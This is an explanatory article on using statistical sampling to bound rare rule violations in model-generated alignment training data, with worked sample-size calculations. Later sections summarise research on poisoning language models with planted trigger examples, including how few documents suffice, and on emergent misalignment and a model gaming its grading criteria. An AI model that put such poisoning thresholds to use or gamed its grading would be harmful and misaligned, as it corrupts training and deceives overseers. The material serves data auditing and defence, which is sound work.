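# Statistical sampling for finding rare rule violations in large synthetic training corpora

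## Alignment training corpora and how they are checked today

Developers first train a large language model on a large body of existing text, then on examples of the behaviour they want. The part of this later training that concerns conduct, such as what the model should refuse, how candid it should be and whose instructions take precedence, is called alignment training. Several developers now publish the standards they train towards, including OpenAI with its Model Spec and Anthropic with a constitution for its Claude models. A written document that sets out how a model should behave is called a specification, and each separately testable rule in it is a clause.

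Developers increasingly use another model to generate training examples, with the specification in its prompt. This is cheap and fast, but it produces far more text than they can read, so they rely on automatic filters and human review of a sample to learn what the text contains. Manufacturers who inspect deliveries of parts and accountants who audit ledgers have a similar problem, and both professions have worked out what they can conclude from a sample of a given size. Their methods can be applied to training data with some adjustments.

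An example is one training item, such as a prompt with its response, and is the unit a reviewer judges. A violation is an example that breaks at least one clause that applies to it. The violation rate is the share of examples in the corpus, or in a named part of it, that are violations. A slant is a consistent departure from the specification across many examples, whether or not any single example is a violation. For instance, if a specification asks for balance on political questions, and thousands of answers each treat two parties fairly but give the same party the last word, every answer might pass review even though the corpus as a whole favors that party.

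### From specification to training data

In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a small pipeline for generating specifications. They first tag each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec by whether it encourages or forbids something, which stage of handling a request it governs, its theme (such as safety, privacy or truthfulness), and which other rules it resembles. A program then draws 8 to 13 rules to make a small specification, with at least one rule from each stage and a range of themes, and sorts them by priority so that conflicts have a fixed resolution. One such specification calls for a warm and gentle tone, very short refusals, no erotica or gore, and attention to the user's long-term goals.

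Several models then write the data. A planner takes a seed prompt and the rules and plans how to make a model break one. An attacker turns the plan into a user message, a defender answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer breaks a rule. If it doesn't, the exchange continues for up to five turns, after which the program drops the attempt. If it does, the program keeps that answer and gives the rules to the model to be trained, which writes a compliant one. The two answers form a preference pair, and training on it makes the compliant answer more likely relative to the other. Because each pair includes a rule-breaking answer on purpose, a pair counts as a violation only when the answer marked as preferred breaks a rule.

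The judge's decision can be a close one. In one published episode, the attacker cast the model as the director of a failing clinic who is offered money by a wealthy donor in return for priority care for one patient. The defender's answer covered medical need, triage, transparency and other sources of funding, but the judge recorded a minor violation because the answer did not tie these points explicitly to the user's long-term goals. A different reader could reasonably have passed the answer. A corpus's violation rate may be 1% or 5% depending on how strictly someone reads a clause like that.

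Wang and colleagues built ten datasets of 277 to 720 pairs, 5,700 in all, at about $0.038 per successful pair. Two million pairs would cost roughly $76,000 at that rate, excluding failed attempts, which is far less than the wages of the people needed to read them. The human checks were also small. In two rounds of 64 rules each, people agreed with a model's tags 97.6% of the time on whether a rule encourages or forbids, and 94.6% of the time on its theme. Wang and colleagues also report that three raters were unanimous on 93.7% of a sample of finished pairs, but this measures agreement rather than the share of correct labels. One of the raters was GPT-5.2, which the paper's cost breakdown also lists as a judge during generation, so a fault that GPT-5.2 tends to miss could have passed both checks.

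*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, describes a larger operation that produced conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem. Claude derived principles from the constitution, then types of prompt for each principle, a scenario for each type, and finally the prompts. It rewrote the prompts to remove recurring patterns, such as users introducing themselves by name. Claude was given part of the constitution when drafting answers, and a fresh instance of Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant passage as the standard.

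Anthropic's pipeline for documents (imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts, fiction) similarly branches from about a hundred document types into several thousand subtypes. Claude writes several documents for each subtype, so a mistake in a subtype's description can pass into all of them. The pipeline then rewrites the documents and scores them to filter out those inconsistent with the constitution.

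The published sizes give a sense of scale. They are in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

- about 10,000 transcripts of a model declining to misbehave, at 30 million tokens
- an advice set of 3 million tokens
- about 12,000 stories, at 30 million tokens
- a document collection of more than 300 million tokens, some of it fiction

The stories average 2,500 tokens. If the other documents are of similar length, the largest collection holds about 120,000 documents. The account describes model-based filtering at each step but doesn't mention a human audit of a random sample.

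In the 10,000 transcripts used by Kutasov and colleagues, an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and a model judge kept only the transcripts in which it did not do so. Training on them lowered the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then sampled new responses with extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, applied the same filter, and removed the instructions before training. With this second set, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets had passed the same filter, but they differed in how much ethical reasoning the responses contained. An audit that checks only whether each example is acceptable can therefore miss properties of the data that affect the trained model's behavior.

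### What developers read, and what they can learn from it

Filters usually run before any human reads the data, and they remove a lot of it. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks for training web-research agents. It kept 5,934 of 17,000 objective tasks, whose answers a program can check against evidence, and 2,227 of 3,000 open-ended tasks, which call for a written report. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with 10,000 web documents and ended with about 4,000 office-work tasks. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which built a training set of 200,091 programming problems with solutions, discarded about 36.9% of its tasks because GPT-5 failed all of their test cases.

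A filter removes only the faults it can recognise, so someone still has to check the examples that pass. These three teams had people read some of them. A fourth team, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), instead had GPT-5.5 check the examples they generated for *CASE*, which train a model to let its written reasoning determine its answer. None of the four corpora follows a behavioural specification the way SpecAlign's does, but the auditing problem is the same, since each corpus has stated requirements and a reader decides whether an example meets them.

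| Corpus | Source | Reader | Sample | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Coder | Wu and colleagues | People | 150 tasks | 90.0% well defined; 87.3% with a correct solution; 87.3% with correct test labels |
| QUEST, objective | Xie and colleagues | People | 100 tasks | 97% to 100% on four criteria |
| QUEST, open-ended | Xie and colleagues | People | 100 tasks | 96% to 98% on three criteria |
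| Agent-R² | Pan and colleagues | People | 100 tasks | 85% feasible; 86% fully matched to the intended workflow; 95% with mutually consistent files |
| CASE | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 500 cases per generated dataset | 98.6% to 100% |

The human samples are probably so small because checking takes so much labour. A single objective task in QUEST can have more than 100 scoring criteria and 2,000 lines of checking code, and reading one took over an hour. None of the four papers bases its sample size on a violation rate the developers had decided was acceptable.

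Most of these are random samples, in which every example in the pool had the same chance of selection, so the findings can be generalized to the rest of the pool. Pan and colleagues say only that their 100 tasks came from the retained set, not how they were chosen. An engineer who opens the first hundred files in a folder can't generalize in this way, because the generating program may have written them all under one clause. Even for a random sample, the number of examples needed depends on which of three things the developer wants to know.

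A sample can be used to estimate the error rate. Wu and colleagues found wrong solutions in 19 of the 150 tasks they sampled, or 12.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the pool they sampled runs from about 8% to 19%. That range is narrow enough to show that the corpus has a substantial error rate, but too wide to detect a small improvement in the next version. An estimate needs a fair number of faulty examples, so the sample must be larger when faults are rarer.

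Another aim is to show that the fault rate lies below some ceiling. A sample with no faults can help establish this. Xie and colleagues found a correct final answer in all 100 objective tasks they read, which is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3%. That rate may be acceptable for a corpus that teaches web research but too high for a clause about weapons, so the developer has to settle the tolerable rate before looking at the sample.

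The remaining aim is to find at least one case, so as to learn that a fault exists and repair it. In X-Coder, 94% of the tasks with incorrect test labels had the same mechanical fault: the problem asked for a function without specifying an input and output format, and the pipeline had produced tests whose expected output was empty. This fault affected about 18 of the 150 tasks, and almost any random sample of that size would include a fault so common. Wu and colleagues then wrote a simple filter to reject the pattern before they assembled the final corpus. The sample need not even be random for this purpose, since someone who suspected the fault could have searched for empty outputs directly. However, cases found by searching can't be used to estimate the fault's rate across the corpus.

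The percentages in the table also depend on what the auditors counted. Pan and colleagues judged 99.8% of their scoring criteria valid, with two inaccurate. Tasks in that corpus have about 15 criteria each, so if the two inaccurate ones were in different tasks, 2% of the tasks had a faulty criterion. The gap is wider for X-Coder. When Wu and colleagues tried their selection method on human-written problems with known answers, the chosen solutions failed 7.85% of individual tests, but 15% of the solutions failed at least one. Anyone measuring the violation rate of a training corpus should count examples, because the model trains on examples.

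A measured error rate also applies only to the stage of the pipeline from which the sample was drawn. In an earlier check of 50 QUEST scoring programs, people found six that misapplied the criteria and two that would not run. In the final training data, only three tasks in 100 had a faulty scoring program. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the selection step in between.

Audits of this kind are more informative when they check criteria that no filter has already applied, because some high scores follow almost automatically from the filters. For CASE, the developers kept a standard example only if its answer matched the known correct one. The audit then checked for the same match, and the score was 100%. The QUEST developers kept an objective task for this stage of training only if the agent's answer earned full marks from the task's own scoring program, so the audit's 100 correct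 answers out of 100 are mainly evidence about the scoring programs. A separate comparison supports those programs, whose verdicts matched human judgements in 108 of 110 cases. In the other two, the programs had accepted a wrong answer.

### A corpus to reason with

The example below is invented because the published corpora differ too much in kind, and come with too little information about where their faults lie, to serve as a single worked case. A developer has used a model to write 2,000,000 examples under a specification of 50 clauses, which is about ten times as many examples as X-Coder has. At two minutes per example, one person working full time would need more than thirty years to read them all.

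Each clause governs 40,000 examples on average, but some govern hundreds of thousands and others only a few thousand, because some situations are more common than others. One of the small clauses, which might require the model to ask for a child's weight before suggesting a dose of medicine, governs 4,000 examples. In 400 of these, the response suggests a dose without asking, and anyone who reads one with the clause in mind can see the violation.

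Those 400 violations make up 10% of the examples for this clause and 0.02% of the corpus. Both rates are correct, but a developer who looks only at the corpus-wide rate may think the problem is negligible, even though a tenth of the examples that teach the model about children's doses are wrong.

An audit the size of those in the table would very probably miss the problem. A random sample of 150 examples from the whole corpus would contain an average of 0.03 of these violations, and would have about a 97% chance of containing none. It would have about a 75% chance of containing no examples from the clause at all. Even a sample of 500 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the 400 violations. If the developer instead drew 100 examples at random from the clause's 4,000, about ten would be violations.

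## How many examples must be read to bound the violation rate

If reviewers read a random sample of the corpus and find no violations, there may still be some in the part they did not read. The developer can bound the violation rate by calculating how high it would have to be for a sample with no violations to be very unlikely. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. Real reviewers miss some, so the true bound is higher.

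### Samples with no violations

If a fraction p of the corpus violates the rule, a randomly drawn example is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and all n examples in a random sample are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, a sample of 100 contains no violations 37% of the time, so finding none in 100 examples is poor evidence that the rate is below 1%. A sample of 299 would contain none slightly less than 5% of the time.

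At 95% confidence, the developer rules out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for n gives the sample size:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is rounded up to a whole example.

| Upper bound on the violation rate | Clean examples needed | Reading time at two minutes each | Violations still possible among 2,000,000 |
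|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | 200 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10,000 hours | 20 |

Making the bound ten times tighter requires reading ten times as many examples. Raising the confidence level adds less reading. A bound of 0.1% at 99% confidence requires 4,603 examples with no violations, about 50% more than at 95%.

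The last column is there because small percentages of large numbers are easy to misjudge. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) makes a similar conversion for models in use, where 99.9% accuracy over a million queries means 1,000 failures and 99.999% means 10.

Manufacturers use the same equation. The industrial standards body ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2023) solves it for p, which gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence for a sample with no defects. In one example, an inspector checks 400 moulded plastic car parts and finds no incomplete ones. The upper bound on the fraction of incomplete parts is 0.57% at 90% confidence and 0.75% at 95%.

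A shortcut called the rule of three avoids the logarithms. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the equation reduces to n ≈ 3/p, or p ≈ 3/n. After 100 examples with no violations, the rule gives a bound of 3%, compared with an exact bound of 2.95%. After 20, it gives 15% compared with 13.9%, so it errs on the side of caution. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their operations, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

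AI developers now publish similar findings of zero violations. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite a study that found no instance of a certain kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs of a model. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.11%. They also fine-tuned a small model to write code that doesn't leak a secret through its running time. Typically, 2,000 runs produced no failures either before or after the fine-tuning. This bounded both rates at about 0.15% but didn't show that the fine-tuning had helped. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand runs. Likewise, a developer who finds no violations in 2,000 examples from an old corpus and none in 2,000 from its replacement has no grounds for calling the new one better.

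Suppose the 400 dosing violations are the only ones in the invented corpus. A random sample of 1,000 examples has about an 18% chance of including at least one. Otherwise, the developer finds none and reports an upper bound of 0.3%, or 6,000 violations, which is correct but 15 times the actual number. For a 95% chance of including at least one violation, reviewers would need to read about 15,000 examples, which would take 500 hours. If they sampled only from the 4,000 examples that the dosing clause governs, they would need just 29 for the same chance.

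### Samples with some violations

A random sample from a good corpus often contains violations. If the corpus has only those 400 violations, its violation rate is 0.02%, well below 0.1%, but a random sample of 2,995 examples still has about a 45% chance of including at least one. If it does, the developer needs a bound that accounts for the number of violations the reviewers found.

If they found k violations, the upper bound is the rate at which a sample of n would contain k or fewer exactly 5% of the time. For one violation, the equation is:

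(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no violations and the second is the chance of exactly one. Statisticians call the solution the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound, which was published in 1934. A spreadsheet can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

When the sample size n is large and the violation rate p is small, the number of violations in a sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = np. The chance of finding no violations is then e⁻ᵐ, which equals 5% when m is 3.00. The chance of finding at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which equals 5% when m is 4.74. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore 3.00/n if the sample contains no violations and 4.74/n if it contains one. ASTM considers the approximation very good when n is at least 100 and np is at most 10.

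Particle physicists use the same factors when a search turns up few events or none, and the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026) lists them.

| Violations found | Factor | Upper bound from 1,000 examples | Approximate sample needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.47% | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.78% | 7,750 |

Financial auditors get the same answers. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from a professional guide for American auditors, gives upper limits of 1.0%, 1.6%, 2.1% and 2.6% for zero, one, two and three errors in 300 items. These limits match the factors divided by 300.

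These are one-sided bounds, which allow a 5% risk that the true violation rate is higher than the bound. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, with 2.5% of the risk on each side. If a sample of n examples contains no violations, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n, so two people can correctly report different "95%" figures from the same sample.

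With one violation in the sample, the upper bound is 4.7 times the observed rate. With ten, the upper bound is 16.96 divided by the sample size, which is only 1.7 times the observed rate. Estimating the rate therefore takes much more reading than putting an upper bound on it. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 40% of its value takes about 24,000 examples by the usual formula and 34,000 by the exact method. A sample of 2,995 with no violations is enough to put the rate below 0.1%, but not to determine how far below.

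### Why the usual margin of error fails near zero

Introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval, the Wald interval, which is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of violations in the sample. It relies on the normal distribution, or bell curve, as an approximation.

If a sample contains no violations, the normal approximation gives an estimated rate p̂ of zero with a margin of error of zero, whether the reviewers read ten examples or ten thousand. With one violation in 1,000 examples, its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.26%, while the exact bound is 0.47%.

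The bell-curve formula calculates its margin of error from the sample itself, so a sample that happens to contain too few violations also produces too small a margin. The formula also assumes a symmetric distribution, but a count of rare events can't fall below zero and has a long tail on the high side.

McGrath and Burke calculated that the 95% interval from a sample of 600 contains the true rate 45% of the time when that rate is 0.1%, and only 6% of the time when it is 0.01%. These figures are almost the same as the chances that 600 examples contain any violations, because nearly all of the intervals that miss the true rate come from samples with no violations.

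A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 examples but only 79.2% with 592. About 15% of samples of this size contain exactly one violation. The upper end of their interval is just above 0.5% at 591 examples and just below it at 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate for any of these samples.

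Textbooks often advise using the formula only when the expected number of violations is at least five. The developer can't check this condition, because the expected number depends on the unknown rate. Brown and colleagues show that even when the condition holds, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true rate as little as 87.5% of the time.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". Because violations come in whole numbers, the method can't produce intervals that contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time. They contain it more often than that, sometimes much more, so they are wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues prefer methods whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and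 colleagues, 2024), which applies these methods to labels in machine-learning datasets, recommends exact intervals and accepts the slightly larger samples they require.

The exact method seems the better choice for setting an upper bound on the violation rate, since the developer wants a guarantee and would rather overstate the rate than understate it. The disagreement also largely disappears when the sample contains no violations. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval as one alternative, but they find its upper limit too low when the count is zero, and their modified version replaces that limit with the exact formula.

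### How much the size of the corpus matters

The formulas so far treat every draw as if the reviewer had put the previous example back. In practice nobody reads the same example twice. Each acceptable example that a reviewer removes leaves the violations as a slightly larger share of what remains, so a clean sample is a little less likely than (1 − p)ⁿ and slightly fewer examples are enough. For a corpus of N examples with D violations, the exact chance of a clean sample is a product of n fractions:

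(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × (N − D − 2)/(N − 2) × …

ASTM prescribes the hypergeometric distribution for a batch of known size. To bound the violation rate at 0.1% in the 2,000,000 examples, it requires reading about three fewer than the 2,995 given by the simpler binomial formula. For a bound of 0.001%, or 20 violations, it reduces the number from about 300,000 to about 278,000. The reduction is larger because the sample is 14% of the corpus. Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the binomial formula is adequate when the sample is less than a tenth of the whole.

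A larger corpus doesn't need a proportionally larger sample. To show that the violation rate is at most 0.1%, a developer needs 2,992 clean examples from a corpus of 2,000,000 and about 2,780 from a corpus of 20,000. The number falls substantially only when the population is very small. For the 4,000 examples under the dosing clause, it is about 2,100, which is more than half of them.

The required sample size changes greatly if the developer wants to rule out a fixed count of violations instead of a rate. A sample containing a share f of the corpus misses any given violation with probability 1 − f, and misses all D violations in the corpus with probability about (1 − f)ᴰ. If there is only one violation, the probability of missing it falls to 5% only when f reaches 95%. To be 95% confident that the corpus contains no violations, reviewers would therefore have to read 95% of it, or 1,900,000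 examples, and find none.

Klie and colleagues assume in their model that errors are independent. The assumption is unnecessary for a simple random sample of individual examples from a fixed corpus, because the randomness comes from the draw. A sample of 1,000 has the same 18% chance of including at least one of the 400 dosing violations whether they are scattered or all come from one faulty template. Clustering does matter when reviewers draw whole groups of related examples.

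The hypergeometric formula reduces the number of examples to read only for claims about the corpus that the reviewers sampled. If the developer wants to know how often the pipeline produces violations, including in future corpora, the population is effectively unlimited, and ASTM uses the binomial formula. Even reading all 2,000,000 examples and finding no violations would bound the pipeline's rate only at about 0.00015%, and that bound would hold only while the prompts and model stayed the same.

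### What 95% confidence means

A 95% upper bound comes from a procedure that is right at least 95% of the time. If a developer sampled many corpora whose violation rate was just above 0.1%, about one in twenty samples of 2,995 examples would still contain no violations, and the reported bound of 0.1% would be wrong. The Particle Data Group stresses that this probability describes the long run of repeated experiments and has no meaning for one fixed interval. ASTM's definitions also give the long-run meaning, but a later passage describes confidence as the probability that the unknown rate is no higher than the bound. Most people would read it that way, but the calculation does not produce that probability.

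The calculation rules out high violation rates but leaves open every rate below the bound, including zero. Reading 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the corpus is clean is an even worse mistake. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes the same limit for disease in animals, where only a perfect test of every animal could prove that a population is free of an infection.

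The guarantee also depends on the developer fixing the procedure before reading any examples. Suppose the plan is to read 2,995 examples, the reviewers find one violation, and the developer decides to continue to 4,740 and pass the corpus if they find no more. Either sample size alone, with its own limit on violations, would give a corpus with a true rate of 0.1% about a 5% chance of passing. But the corpus now has two chances to pass, which raises the total to about 7.6%. Physicists have a related problem, which the Particle Data Group calls "flip-flopping". An experimenter who looks at the data before deciding whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided interval can end up with less than the stated confidence.

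An upper bound can mislead when someone uses it as an estimate in a further calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at less than 2%, while using the paper's best estimate of that rate put it at about 5%. The upper bound was a cautious figure for false positives, but using it made the disorder look less likely.

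### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian calculation gives a probability for the violation rate itself. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the developer believes about the rate before sampling, and updates that prior with the sample result. A common choice of prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which becomes Beta(a, b + n) after n clean examples. The upper bound is then the value that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below.

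A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely and gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), practically the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians also use to represent ignorance, gives a bound of about 0.19% after 1,000 clean examples, compared with 0.30% for the uniform prior. A developer whose earlier corpora had violation rates of around 0.1% might choose Beta(1, 1000), which would lower the bound to 0.15%. That prior has the same effect as reading about 1,000 more clean examples, so the developer needs a good reason to believe that the new corpus resembles the old ones.

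Winkler and colleagues argue for using prior knowledge. In their main example, none of the 167 patients given a new X-ray contrast agent has a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. This prior lowers the upper bound to 0.11%.

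They are right that a rate of 50% was never plausible. But their prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), also implies even odds, before anyone has seen a patient, that the new agent causes fewer than two reactions per billion people. They don't mention this, and someone could accept both stated assumptions and still find it absurd. Much of the improvement in the bound comes from this implication.

The choice of prior matters even more when a Bayesian calculates the probability that a corpus has no violations at all. If reviewers read 2,995 of 2,000,000 examples and find no violations, that probability is 0.15% under the uniform prior, about 4% under the Jeffreys prior, and about 76% under the prior from the contrast-agent example. Anyone who reports a Bayesian figure should therefore state the prior and, as the Particle Data Group advises, show how the answer changes under a different one.

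## How many violations a corpus can tolerate

The formulas above calculate a sample size from a tolerable rate, the highest violation rate a developer will accept, but the developer has to choose that rate. Accountants base theirs on materiality, the size of error that would change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The closest equivalent for training data is the amount of bad data that changes how the trained model behaves. Researchers can measure this by training models on data with known numbers of bad examples.

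The harm might depend on violations' share of the corpus. In that case, 4,999 other examples dilute each of the 400 dosing violations in the invented corpus, and a larger corpus can tolerate proportionally more violations. Or the harm might depend on the number of violations, so that a model learns the same thing from 400 of them however many other examples the corpus contains. The difference matters for auditing because only a limit on the number requires the sample to grow in proportion to the corpus.

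### Evidence from planted examples

Most of the evidence about absolute numbers of violations comes from security research, in which someone plants examples that teach a model to misbehave when a cue, called a trigger, appears in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training text to teach it to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 documents, models of every size learned the behaviour, although the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the researchers saw no attack succeed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

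They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the effect of a given number of planted examples. In each planted example, the model complied with a harmful request that contained the trigger, and each was paired with an example in which it refused a harmful request without the trigger. Bad examples therefore always made up half of the data on harmful requests, and the added clean data was about other things. By analogy, the 1,996,000 examples outside the dosing clause might not dilute the 400 violations within it. The experiment doesn't show whether adding correct dosing examples would.

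There are other reasons for caution. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, the researchers designed every planted document to teach it, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the behaviour survives realistic alignment training. When they continued training on clean text alone, a different planted behaviour slowly weakened.

Later work supports the view that the absolute number of bad examples matters, but not that 250 is a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of bad and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. No planted behaviour took hold with fewer than 750 bad examples, even when these were 49% of the data.

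In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour and then trained the models further on clean data. When planted documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and on 92.7% for one with 4 billion. With another trigger, cutting the planted documents 200-fold, to 2,500, reduced the larger model's figure from 20.0% to 1.4% in single runs. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so these results don't separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the corpus.

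It is also unclear how far developers can rely on later training to remove such effects. The behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted survived three further stages of clean training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), bad examples making up 2% of the refusal training data were enough to plant a behaviour during fine-tuning, but later clean preference training deactivated it.

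### Evidence from measured shares

Other researchers mix good and bad examples in different proportions and look for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly incorrect health advice, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75%. Because every set was the same size, 25% always meant 1,500 examples, so the experiment can't show whether the proportion or the number of bad examples mattered.

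They caution that 25% is not a lower bound. At 5% bad data, their behavioural tests found no misalignment, but a pattern of internal activity that they associate with toxic characters was already stronger.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) used sets of the same size and found noticeable moral misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than about 75% of the data was incorrect, and none in coding. The paper is a poor guide to lower percentages because it contradicts itself. According to its abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance within the subject, but according to its results section, the effect at those percentages is insignificant.

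Tests on ordinary questions may miss much of the effect of bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3% were misaligned with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% would therefore remove most of the bad data but little of its effect. Some misalignment remained at 5%, and on certain questions it peaked at an intermediate share.

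The same test suggests that training on correct examples may not fully remove misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 200 correct examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave such models up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models could pass the standard questions yet still misbehaved when prompts resembled the code data.

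Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used more realistic material. They sampled two real post-training corpora and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples with faulty ones, such as answers that flatter the user or hide uncertainty. Each resulting set had 1,000 examples. They then recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour had clearly become more common. In the corpus with added flattery, the proportion of kinds that increased was only slightly higher with 50% faulty examples than with none. This measure is coarse because it records whether each kind increased but not by how much. The lowest replacement rate, 10%, equals the violation rate within the dosing clause but is 500 times the rate in the invented corpus as a whole.

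The lowest share with a reported effect in these four studies is 5%. The studies don't establish that 1% is safe or that a limit of 0.1% is necessary.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

Both hypotheses assume that adding clean data either weakens a fault or leaves it unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it strengthens the fault. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

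A similar pattern appeared with misalignment. The bad examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under instructions to care only about passing. When all 970 training examples were bad, 6.7% of the trained model's answers under those instructions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 of the examples (20%) were bad, 15.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. In the first set of lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so either could account for the link to German, and training mostly attaches it to the task. Lists for other users break the link with the task and leave the name as the better predictor. If b is the number of bad examples and g the number of clean ones, the model shows a fraction L of the unwanted trait when the trigger appears:

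L = 1 / (1 + c/b + c/(a + qg))

The value q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to attach the trait through training to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, L is 0.03 for 5,000 bad examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With 50 bad examples, L stays near 0.03 however many clean ones there are. In the German experiment, the minimum was about 500 bad examples.

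A lower violation rate is therefore not always safer. If a developer lowers the rate by generating more correct examples on the same subject instead of removing the violations, the violations could have a larger effect. This seems less likely at very low rates. In the German experiment, more clean data weakened the effect again once a batch (the group of examples used in one training step) contained fewer than one bad example on average. The invented corpus has one dosing violation per 5,000 examples, so most batches would contain none unless they were very large. The language-model experiments also used only two small models.

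### Are accidental violations as potent?

All of these numbers may be a poor guide to a developer's own mistakes, which could do far less damage than planted examples. Planted examples share a trigger and all teach the same behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

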